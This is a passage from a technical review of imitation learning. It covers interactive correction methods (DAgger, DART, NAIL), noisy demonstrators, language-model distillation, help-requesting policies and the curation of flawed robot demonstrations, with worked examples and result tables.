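With ε = 0.01, H = 100 and u = 3, the regret is at most 3, whereas the bound εH² is 100. The improvement depends on u being small, which means the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is close to H and the two bounds are about the same.

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small ε on its own states, and keeping all the old data makes this possible. Each round tests the current policy on new states before training on them. Over about uH rounds, ignoring logarithms, the average error in these tests approaches that of the single policy that would have done best across all rounds. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Deep networks do not have such a loss, and the guarantee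 is also weak if no policy in the class does well on the collected states.

DAgger is demanding for a human demonstrator, who has to show, for example, how they would steer a car while the learner controls it. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) list three problems in *DART*: people find the corrections tedious, a half-trained robot may enter dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing. In their simulation of a walking humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the demonstrator.

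### Disturbing the demonstrator instead

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) keeps the demonstrator in control but adds random noise to the commands before they reach the robot. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the demonstrator has to bring it back. The recordings then include these corrections, and the robot never has to follow a bad policy.

Laskey and colleagues choose the noise to resemble the learner's own mistakes. After a first batch of demonstrations, they train a provisional policy π̂ and compare its action with the demonstrator's in each recorded state. The covariance matrix of the noise, which sets its size in each direction, is the average of

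(π̂(s) − π*(s)) (π̂(s) − π*(s))ᵀ.

If the provisional policy's errors are mostly sideways, the noise pushes mostly sideways too. The developers then scale the noise to match the total error they expect from the final policy, collect another batch of data and retrain on all the batches.

DART performed as well as DAgger in four simulated locomotion tasks. On the humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computing time, and the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%. Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard and reach a mustard bottle. Each person recorded 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions, so every policy trained on 40.

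| Noise in the last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| Scaled to 3 times the provisional policy's error | 79% |
| Scaled to 6 times the provisional policy's error | 72% |

The stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators to handle. The sample was small, with only four demonstrators, all with robotics experience, but the gain over plain recording is large for the same number of demonstrations.

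The theory behind DART is weaker than the experiments. It gives an upper bound on the gap between error on the recordings and error in rollouts. This bound is infinite without noise and finite with it, but that does not prove that noise shrinks the actual gap. The theory also assumes that the noise does not change how the demonstrator behaves. Laskey and colleagues add that noise gives no improvement if the policy can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data.

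### Fixed noise and action chunks

Both DAgger and DART need a partly trained policy during data collection. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that continuous control does not require one. They start from Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that small errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with H, and propose one remedy for stable systems and another for unstable ones.

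Robot arms are often stable when the policy commands a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. The danger then is that the policy's own corrections may enlarge a deviation that would otherwise shrink. Action chunking gives the deviation time to shrink before the policy corrects it again.

Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step when left alone, but a bad response at the start of each chunk makes them up to five times as large. A chunk of 16 actions then multiplies them by at most 5 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.93, so they shrink over time, whereas with chunks of 5 the factor can reach about 2.95 and they can grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that, once the chunks are long enough, the error in rollouts is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, and the constant does not depend on H. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability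 constants.

The robot has to execute the whole chunk, because predicting 16 actions, executing only one and then predicting again brings back the problem. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. The robot had complete information about the state in this task, so chunking helped for some reason other than making up for missing observations.

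In an unstable system, chunking is risky because errors grow while the policy acts without new observations, so the demonstrations have to be recorded differently. Zhang and colleagues add noise of a fixed size, equally in all directions, to the demonstrator's commands. They record the intended commands without the noise, so the learner does not have to average it out. They also leave some demonstrations undisturbed, because if all of them were noisy, the data would follow a slightly different path from the demonstrator's normal one. In their worst-case example, using only noisy demonstrations leaves a squared error that grows with the fourth power of the noise size, however many recordings there are.

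This method requires a demonstrator who reliably recovers from small pushes, but no second round of collection. Fixed noise did about as well as the iterative methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and was more reliable than DAgger or DART on the humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had found that equal noise in all directions performed poorly, but they had set the noise's standard deviation to 1 for every control without tuning it. The size of the noise may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

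| Approach | Who controls the robot during collection | What the demonstrator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| More recordings | Demonstrator | Perform the task |
| Action chunking | Demonstrator | Perform the task |
| Fixed noise | Demonstrator, with disturbances in some episodes | Perform the task and recover from pushes |
| DART | Demonstrator, with disturbances fitted to the learner's errors | The same, in at least two batches |
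| DAgger | Mostly the learner | Name the right action in states the learner reached, over many rounds |

### When the demonstrator makes the mistakes

DART and fixed noise disturb the robot but record the action the demonstrator intended. When the demonstrator slips, the recording contains the wrong action, which also affects everything recorded after it. Sriraman and colleagues study this case with their noisy expert, (1 − η)π* + ην, where η is the share of stray actions and ν is their distribution.

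Suppose first that the learner has only recordings but knows η and ν exactly. It can then search for the policy π whose noisy version, (1 − η)π + ην, best explains the data. To come within ε of the clean expert, it needs up to about

n = (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log|Π| / ε

recordings, where ε is the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectories. Without noise, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is 1 and the horizon drops out. With noise, it grows exponentially:

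| Noise share η | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 187 |
| 0.2 | 136 | 7.7 billion |

At η = 0.05, a 20-step task may therefore need about 3 times as many recordings as it would with a clean expert, and a 100-step task about 190 times as many.

Most of the factor arises because few recordings are free of slips. In a task where the crucial decision comes last and any earlier slip leads somewhere else, only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the recordings at η = 0.05, about 1 in 170, show what the expert does at that decision. The remaining factor of (1 − η)^−2, about 1.1, comes from noise in the answers themselves.

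Sriraman and colleagues construct tasks with only three possible actions in which no offline method avoids the exponential growth, even if the clean expert is deterministic. But these tasks are worst cases. If an operator fumbles a can and then picks it up again, the recording soon returns to ordinary states and is useful for the later steps.

The formula also assumes that ν does not strongly favour actions that the policies under comparison rarely take. This assumption always holds for deterministic policies. When it fails, the number of recordings also grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

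### How NAIL learns from noisy answers

Interaction changes which states the noise can reach. If the learner acts and the noisy expert only says what it would have done, a stray answer spoils one label but does not send the rest of the episode off course. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) uses this as follows:

1. Give every policy in Π the same weight.
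2. Run the weighted mixture of all the policies for one episode.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in each state the mixture reached.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by the probability that its noisy version would have given all those answers, raised to the power 1/H.
5. After n rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

Policies that fit the answers poorly lose weight, so the mixture increasingly acts like the clean expert and visits the same states. The method needs at most about H² · log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds, which is polynomial in H. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that, for some experts that vary their actions, any interactive method needs a number of rounds at least proportional to H.

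NAIL requires the values of η and ν. Without them, the clean expert may be impossible to identify. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. The driver might always mean to turn left but slip 10% of the time, or might never slip and deliberately turn right 10% of the time. The behavior is the same in both cases, so neither more recordings nor more questions can tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal if turning right has bad consequences.

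A variant called NAILGUN resolves this by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic. It needs only upper limits on the noise share (α) and on how often the noise produces any particular action (ρ). If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the intended action is more common than any single wrong one. NAILGUN multiplies a policy's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) each time the policy agrees with an answer, which is about 44 for α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01. At each step it takes the action with the most total weight.

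The table compares the guarantees for H = 100, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and the log|Π| factor they all share.

| Method | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone, noise known | (1 − η)^−(H+2) / ε | 3,700 |
| NAIL, noise known | H² / (ε²(1 − η)²) | 4.4 million |
| NAILGUN, deterministic expert | 1 / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) | 22 |

Comparing guarantees only by whether they grow exponentially or polynomially can mislead at ordinary task lengths. In this example, NAIL's guarantee is better than the one for recordings only beyond about 280 steps. NAIL's guarantee may be loose, and it covers experts and kinds of noise that the first row excludes. The case for interaction is strongest when the expert is deterministic, because NAILGUN's guarantee then does not depend on H.

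Neither algorithm removes systematic error, because the demonstrator gives the same wrong answer however often the learner queries a state. NAILGUN's assumptions rule this case out, since the noise share in such a state is 100%.

### On-policy distillation with a noisy teacher

On-policy distillation is interactive imitation between language models, in which a teacher model grades a student model's drafts. In the forward version, the teacher generates a next token at each point in the student's draft, and the student trains to predict that token. In the reverse version, the student generates the token, and training raises or lowers the student's probability for it according to the probability the teacher assigns it.

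NAIL keeps a separate weight for every policy, which is impossible for a neural network, so Sriraman and colleagues tested a simpler change to on-policy distillation that their theory suggests. In the standard method, the student draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities. In their versions, NAIL-F (forward) and NAIL-R (reverse), the student always writes its most probable token, so its draft contains fewer random errors.

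The first experiment trained a one-layer transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down the running total after each one. The teacher replaced a fifth of its tokens with random digits (η = 0.2), and after its first wrong total, all its later tokens were random. Only about 0.3% of the recorded solutions, fewer than 9,000 of the 3 million in the training set, were free of errors. The model learned nothing from supervised fine-tuning on these recordings or from either form of standard distillation. NAIL-F and NAIL-R both reached perfect accuracy.

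The noise in this experiment was unusually harsh. A real teacher could often continue correctly from a wrong running total, but this one gave random feedback after any mistake in the student's draft, even at the supposedly clean setting of η = 0. That probably explains why standard forward distillation stayed near chance at that setting, while supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. The NAIL versions remained stable across shorter sums and lower noise levels. In some of these runs, supervised fine-tuning learned faster with a little noise than with clean recordings, perhaps because the noise exposed the student to states outside the normal path, as DART does deliberately.

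The other test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student, both Gemma 3 models. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which a model draws its tokens. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where it often produced random characters. The student solved 9.09% before training.

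With the teacher at temperature 1, all the interactive methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, and the two forward versions reached roughly 40%. With the teacher at temperature 4, supervised fine-tuning and standard distillation scored zero. According to the main text, only NAIL-R learned in this condition, but according to the appendix, both NAIL versions rose above the student's original 9.09%. Either way, at least one student learned from a teacher that could not finish a single problem correctly. The teacher must still have given the right next token enough probability to help when the draft before it made sense.

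These are small models by current standards, and developers rarely run a teacher at temperature 4. The experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they don't show how much interaction would help with the errors of an ordinary teacher or a human writer. Interactive training also took longer, at about 24 hours per run on GSM-8K compared with 3 for supervised fine-tuning, although Sriraman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own setup.

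### Why a clean demonstrator changes the answer

Foster and colleagues found that when the expert is clean, interaction brings no general gain over behaviour cloning with the log loss. This is compatible with the results for noisy experts, because a learner that matches a clean expert never leaves the recorded states. When the expert is noisy, few recordings contain the states that the clean expert would reach at step 100, but a learner that has mastered the first 99 steps can reach those states itself and ask the expert what to do there.

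The finding for clean experts concerns the worst case over all tasks and assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. In most of the cases where interaction with clean demonstrators succeeded, that assumption did not hold. In Super Tux Kart, a linear rule had to copy a person using 475 pixels as input. In Super Mario Bros., the planner used information that the learner never received. On GSM-8K, the student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. In each case the learner could not avoid some mistakes, so it benefited from learning what to do after one.

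It therefore makes sense to record more demonstrations by default when the demonstrator is accurate, the policy can represent what the demonstrator does, and performance is still improving with more data. Corrections are worth the extra effort when rollouts keep ending in states that no recording contains, or when the task is long and slips are common and hard to recover from. On a physical robot, disturbing the demonstrator during recording often gives much of the same benefit at less risk.

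### Policies that ask for help

DAgger requires the demonstrator to label every state, including the easy ones. A learner can instead query the demonstrator only when its policy is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews several such methods. Menda and colleagues (2019) hand control to the demonstrator when several separately trained imitators disagree. Hoque and colleagues (2021) start querying when the learner's predicted error rises above one threshold and stop only when it falls below a lower one, which leads to more queries but fewer interruptions.

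All of these experiments took place in environments that restart after a failure. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for settings without restarts, such as a company with only one car to crash or a sales representative who can't begin a client relationship again. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each one whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it works as follows:

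1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps those whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

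Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain. One assigns probability 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to steering, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.2. If one model assigned probability 1 to braking and the other assigned probability 1 to steering, the imitator would always ask for help.

This caution limits the probability of every action. If the true model is still on the list, the lowest probability that any listed model gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. The demonstrator may also choose that action after a request for help, so its total probability is at most (1 + q) times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge, where q is the chance of asking. These factors multiply over time, so the bound is useful only if requests become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that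 they do, and they also bound the probability under the imitator of any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. The result holds in any environment, but the demonstrator's true policy must be among the initial models.

They use a simulated travel agent, who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, to illustrate how often the imitator asks for help. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong. The imitator began with 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

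That is a modest number of questions, but the example is far simpler than a robot or a language model. Nobody can list and update every plausible neural network, so a practical version would have to rely on a few trained networks that may all be wrong in the same way. Keeping more models on the list makes the imitator safer but increases the number of questions. The demonstrator must also remain available indefinitely, because the chance of a question approaches zero but training has no fixed end. The guarantee compares the imitator with the demonstrator's actual behaviour, so it does not protect against harmful actions that the demonstrator often takes.

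## Finding and removing bad demonstrations

Even when the demonstrator is no longer available, a project can still choose which recordings to train on. This is curation, and it usually has five steps:

1. Give each demonstration a quality score.
2. Rank the demonstrations by score.
3. Drop the worst, often between a quarter and three quarters of the set.
4. Train a new policy on the rest.
5. Compare its success rate in rollouts with that of a policy trained on all the data, and with that of a policy trained on a random subset of the same size.

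If the new policy beats one trained on the random subset, the score carries useful information. The new policy may still do worse than one trained on all the demonstrations, in which case the project should have kept them all. Some training methods keep every demonstration but give the doubtful ones less weight or repair them. Developers of language models also filter misaligned text.

### Consistent actions and varied states

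In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) judge a dataset by whether a policy trained on it visits the same states as the demonstrator. They name two properties that affect this. Action divergence is the difference between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's in a given state. Transition diversity is how much the next state varies when the same action is taken in the same state, for example because a can slides a little differently each time.

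Their first theorem says that the mismatch between the two sets of visited states is at most

(1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · Dₜ,

where Dₜ is the average action divergence at step t, in the states the policy reaches, and t runs from 0 to H − 1. In a 100-step episode, divergence at the first step counts 100 times as much as divergence at the last.

Variety in states helps because it shows the policy what to do away from the usual path. If the environment pushes a robot arm somewhere new, the demonstrator's next action is still a sensible response, but if the demonstrator's own erratic movements take the arm there, the recordings contain those erratic actions along with the new states.

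Belkhale and colleagues separated the two effects with scripted demonstrators in two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to move around an obstacle. In the other, called Square, a robot arm had to fit a square nut onto a peg. They added noise either to the environment or to the demonstrator's actions, and chose the amounts so that both kinds of noise spread the states equally. With 1,000 demonstrations of the first task or 200 of the second, policies trained with noisy actions did only moderately worse than those trained with a noisy environment. With 10 or 50 demonstrations they did much worse, because a few noisy examples are not enough to average out the errors. DART avoids this problem by recording the action the demonstrator intended.

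Too much variety also spreads a small dataset thin. Suppose the demonstrator has left the same state N times. Belkhale and colleagues estimate the chance that the policy's next state lies within a distance ε of a recorded one as

1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N,

where σ is the size of the environment's noise, d is the number of dimensions of the state and erf is the error function of the normal distribution. With d = 3 and ε = σ, ten recordings give a 78% chance. Doubling the noise cuts this to 19%. With 50 recordings, the same doubling only reduces the chance from nearly 100% to 66%.

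Consistency is hard to measure in human data. On Square, policies trained on demonstrations from the least skilled operators succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the most skilled, yet the two groups had almost the same measured variance in their actions. The weaker operators gripped the nut in different places, which a step-by-step measure can miss. Demonstration length was a better indicator of quality. It was about 350 steps for the least skilled group and 190 for the most skilled.

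### Scores that need only the recordings

Skilled people move smoothly, so demonstrations can be scored by their smoothness. In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) use spectral arc length, a measure from rehabilitation medicine. They split the arm's speed over time into frequencies, plot the logarithm of each frequency's strength, and measure the length of the curve. Tremor and hesitation add high frequencies, which make the curve longer. Their second measure is how far the arm's path departs from a smooth curve fitted to it. They compute this separately for the stretches before and after each grip, so that it does not penalise the abrupt movements that contact requires. On Transport, a two-arm task, training on the 50 of 300 demonstrations with the best spectral arc length gave a 16% higher success rate than training on all 300.

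Outlier scores help identify unusual demonstrations. An isolation forest represents each demonstration with a few numbers, such as its average and largest action, then repeatedly splits the set at random values of those numbers. A demonstration that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a low score. When the numbers describe only actions, the score can miss a demonstration in which the operator moves normally but opens the gripper at the wrong moment.

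Other scores also compare where the arm went. The k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) score summarises the states and actions of each demonstration and measures how far that summary is from the most similar ones. Trajectory alignment compares each demonstration's path through the states with the average path of the dataset.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose DemInf, which scores how much the state reveals about the action:

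I(S; A) = entropy(A) − entropy(A | S).

The first term is high when the actions vary overall, and the second is low when the action is predictable from the state. Suppose the can is on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the rest. An operator who always reaches towards the can scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. One who always reaches left scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one who reaches at random scores 1 − 1 = 0.

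Common neural-network estimators of this quantity need around a million samples. To work with 40 to 300 demonstrations, DemInf first compresses each state and each short run of actions into a few numbers. For every recorded step, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar step, judged by state and action together. It then counts how many steps have a state within that distance, and how many have an action within it. If many steps have similar states but different actions, the state count is high and the score is low. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Hejna and colleagues do not drop individual low-scoring steps, because the step where the gripper closes is hard to predict but necessary.

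Training on only the demonstrations DemInf selected improved success on the Can task by more than 10% compared with training on all of them. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on DemInf's best 30, even though the operators had deliberately made mistakes in half of the 60. Training on a random 30 worked far worse than either. DemInf also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and it gives high scores to long pauses because doing nothing is easy to predict.

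### A fast score tested on novice users

DemInf took about 300 minutes to rank a set of 300 demonstrations in tests by Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. Their own score, published in May 2026, took 10 seconds. It applies a Fourier transform to the position of the robot's hand and adds up the power at all frequencies:

W = Σ |X(Ω)|²,

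where X(Ω) is the strength of frequency Ω and the sum also covers the three spatial coordinates. Demonstrations with a high W go first, on the reasoning that jerky corrections add power.

Sojib and colleagues tested the score on Layman2, a set of simulated demonstrations by 15 novices. On the Can task, policies that received the object's exact position succeeded 31% of the time when trained on all the data and 86% when trained on the better half by this score. Training on the half selected by DemInf gave 78%, and training on demonstrations selected by human skill labels gave 71%.

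Sojib and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, to open a microwave. Five older adults, four of whom gave ages between 79 and 86, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations. For each person, they trained one policy on all of that person's demonstrations and others on the best 60% by each score, then ran 20 rollouts per policy.

| Participant | All demonstrations | DemInf's 60% | Power score's 60% |
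|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Mean | 15% | 27% | 38% |

Training on about a dozen demonstrations therefore worked better than training on about twenty. The individual figures are rough because each policy was tested with only 20 rollouts, but for all five people, selecting demonstrations by power score worked as well as or better than using the full data.

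The explanation for this success is probably wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, point out that, by a standard identity for Fourier transforms,

W = T · Σₜ ‖xₜ‖² = T² · (average of ‖xₜ‖²),

where T is the number of steps and xₜ the position of the hand at step t. Shuffling the positions into random order would leave W unchanged, so W cannot measure smoothness. The average squared position varies little within a task, which leaves T² to decide the ranking. On Square, the rank correlation between W and length was 0.999, and selecting half the data by either one gave the same 150 demonstrations.

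The gains for novices may still be real, because people who fumble take longer. But sorting the recordings by duration could produce nearly the same ranking, and that ranking is likely to fail on tasks where the slower method is better.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

CUPID, a method that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, estimates how the policy's success would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. It works as follows:

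1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and label each rollout +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each action in each rollout, estimate how much every recorded step made that action more or less likely.
4. Multiply these influences by the rollout's label and add them up for each demonstration.

Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would answer the question in step 3 directly, but at great cost. CUPID approximates the answer with

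−∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ · M⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a).

Here (s′, a′) is a step of the rollout, (s, a) is a recorded step, ℓ is the training loss and M is the matrix of ℓ's second derivatives. The first factor gives the direction to move the network's weights to make the rollout's action more likely. M⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights in each direction. The last factor gives the direction in which the recorded step moves the weights.

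In Agia and colleagues' TuckBox task, a robot had to put a box under a shelf, either by sliding it (80 demonstrations) or by first picking it up and moving it (40). The researchers then shifted the weight inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the box and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. DemInf gave the pick-and-place demonstrations low scores because they were more varied, and its policy kept sliding the box. CUPID used rollouts with the altered box, whereas no score computed from the demonstrations alone could have reflected that change.

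Results on ordinary mixed-skill data are less consistent. On the novices' Can data, Sojib and colleagues measured 21% success after curation with CUPID, compared with 31% without curation. Xu and colleagues computed the scores with three separately trained policies, and the rankings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.31. Much of the ranking therefore depends on randomness in a single training run.

### Bedi's audit of seven scores

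Real datasets rarely record which demonstrations are bad. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) therefore planted known defects in 40% of a set of clean, scripted pick-and-place demonstrations and tested seven scores on the result. One version had subtle defects (shaky actions, tremor, a detour or an early cut-off). The other had a systematic error, in which the gripper opened while carrying the object.

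Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations drawn from those its filter had kept, so differences in quantity did not affect the comparison. Bedi ran each policy 50 times and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. The detection figure in the table (AUROC) is the chance that a random clean demonstration scores higher than a random defective one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely backwards. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

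| Score | Detection, subtle | Success, subtle | Detection, systematic | Success, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | – | 55.3% ± 0.9 | – | 36.0% ± 4.3 |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% ± 10.9 | 0.54 | 35.3% ± 2.5 |
| kNN | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% ± 4.3 |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% ± 5.0 |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% ± 15.5 | 0.50 | 38.7% ± 5.0 |
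| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% ± 9.1 | 0.24 | 27.3% ± 6.8 |
| Variability of actions | 0.00 | 41.3% ± 20.2 | 0.47 | 30.7% ± 3.4 |
| Ensemble of action features | 0.00 | 56.0% ± 16.1 | 0.29 | 32.0% ± 5.7 |
| Perfect filtering | – | 72.0% ± 4.9 | – | 62.7% ± 4.7 |

With subtle defects, the isolation forest did almost as well as perfect filtering, but the success rates in this version are weak evidence. Filtering by smoothness gave a 70.0% success rate even though it detected defects no better than chance. The ensemble ranked nearly every defective demonstration as more suspect than the clean ones, yet its policy succeeded no more often than the one trained on uncurated data. The detection figures varied far less between seeds than the success rates did.

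With the systematic error, only kNN clearly helped. It recovered 12 of the 27 percentage points between no curation and perfect filtering, or about 45%, although Bedi describes this as a third. Trajectory alignment detected the defect fairly well but barely improved the policy. Bedi suggests that comparing each demonstration with the average of the whole dataset dilutes the signal, since most of the data is clean, and that kNN dilutes it less by comparing each demonstration with its closest neighbours.

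The simulator was a toy without realistic contact physics, and Bedi chose the systematic error partly because it barely changes the action statistics. The experiment therefore cannot show how often action-only scores miss real mistakes. The results also depend heavily on chance because there were only three seeds. With perfect filtering, the policies trained on clean demonstrations in both versions, yet their success rates differ by nine points.

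### Good detectors and good policies

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) next used LIBERO, a simulator with realistic contact, and 80 demonstrations, 64 of which released the object early. The method that best detected these bad demonstrations produced nearly the worst policy. It was based on when the gripper opened and scored 0.80 for detection, but its policy succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Trajectory alignment scored 0.64, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time. Training on all 80 demonstrations gave a success rate of 3.3%, compared with 93.3% for training on only the 16 clean ones.

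These numbers are a poor guide to which score to use. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations, of which at most 16 could be clean, so at least 44 were defective. Even a perfect ranking would have lowered the defective share only from 80% to 73%. If such a small change can raise success from 3% to 90%, the policy was probably so close to the boundary between holding the object and letting go that small differences in the data or the random seed decided the outcome.

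The results in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) fit this reading. On one task, the same filter led to success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% with five different seeds, an average of 58%, compared with 64% without any filter. The paper also tested scoring each phase of the movement separately and averaging the rankings. This was not the best strategy on any of the three tasks, probably because three of the four phases contained no defect and diluted the signal from the one that did.

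The LIBERO experiment also showed that differences in recording length can make detection tests misleading. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the limit of 500. Five of the scores separated the two groups perfectly until Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps. The isolation forest then fell from 1.00 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Trajectory alignment, kNN and the isolation forest also relied in this experiment on known clean demonstrations as their reference, which a project with unlabelled data does not have.

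### When dropping data costs more than it gains

Suppose 30 of 100 demonstrations are bad, and a filter removes 80% of the bad ones but also 10% of the good ones. It removes 24 bad and 7 good demonstrations. That leaves 69, of which 6 are bad, so the share of bad demonstrations falls from 30% to about 9%. If only 5 of the 100 were bad, the same filter would remove 4 bad demonstrations and 9 or 10 good ones. It removes more good demonstrations than bad ones whenever fewer than one in nine are bad.

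Kulkarni and colleagues describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for the error after keeping k demonstrations of T steps each:

error ≈ σ²(k) + C · d / (kT).

The first term is the average noise in the remaining actions, which falls as the filter removes noisy demonstrations. The second is the error from limited data, which rises as k shrinks and also depends on the complexity of the policy, d, and a constant, C.

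The first term overstates the benefit when the noise is random, because a policy can still learn the average action. In ordinary least-squares regression, the error in that average is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of examples. If the variance is 1 in good demonstrations and v in bad ones, the error in the example is proportional to (70 + 30v)/100² before filtering and (63 + 6v)/69² afterwards. Filtering therefore reduces the error if v is above about 3.6 and increases it if v is lower.

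Filtering is more worthwhile when the errors are systematic. If the bad demonstrations all share the same wrong action, a policy trained with squared-distance loss on the unfiltered data moves 30% of the way towards that action, compared with 9% after filtering. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this shift. In a very small set, losing 31% of the examples may still outweigh this benefit.

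The calculation also treats all good demonstrations as interchangeable. Filters tend to drop unusual ones, which may include the only recordings of a can against the wall. Selecting for variety, however, can favor poor demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues tested one diversity score on Square, 51 of the 75 demonstrations selected came from the least skilled operators. The policy trained on those 75 succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 60% to 63% for three random subsets of the same size.

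Xu and colleagues' results for Square show that dropping data can hurt performance when every demonstration is successful and only skill varies. The full set of 300 demonstrations gave 79.7% success.

| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | Smoothest (spectral arc length) | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 62.8% |

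Keeping only 75 demonstrations lowered performance by about 17 points, whichever of these scores was used to choose them. No selection in the study was significantly better than the full set, although a gain of up to about 6 points from keeping 225 with CUPID is within the uncertainty. Agia and colleagues also found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square, while about 15% of the data was enough for a simple lifting task.

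Some reported gains may come from the way researchers test. Xu and colleagues first scored each training run by its best saved version, using 50 rollouts per version. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version of the same runs, with 200 rollouts, success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shortest 225.

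Curation is most promising when a large share of the demonstrations is poor, as with the novices in Layman2. When the operators are competent and all their demonstrations succeed, keeping every demonstration is the safer default.

Influence scores are often impractical for a project with little data. CUPID needs a policy that is safe to run, 25 rollouts on a real robot or about 100 in simulation, and a reliable success label for each rollout. The calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy, and Xu and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours for each policy they used for scoring. In the time it takes to set up and label 25 rollouts, an operator could probably record a similar number of new demonstrations. A person can also check a small set by eye. Watching 100 half-minute recordings takes 50 minutes and lets the viewer spot a dropped can that a smoothness score would miss.

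## Training methods for flawed demonstrations and how well they hold up

No single training method is best for all flawed demonstrations. If errors are random and most recorded actions are right, a method that favours the most common action, or corrects unusual ones, can recover much of the lost performance. If most of the demonstrations are poor, the methods that still work need additional information, such as a small set of demonstrations known to be good, the position of the target, or a person's judgement of which attempt went better.

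### Plain cloning on human recordings

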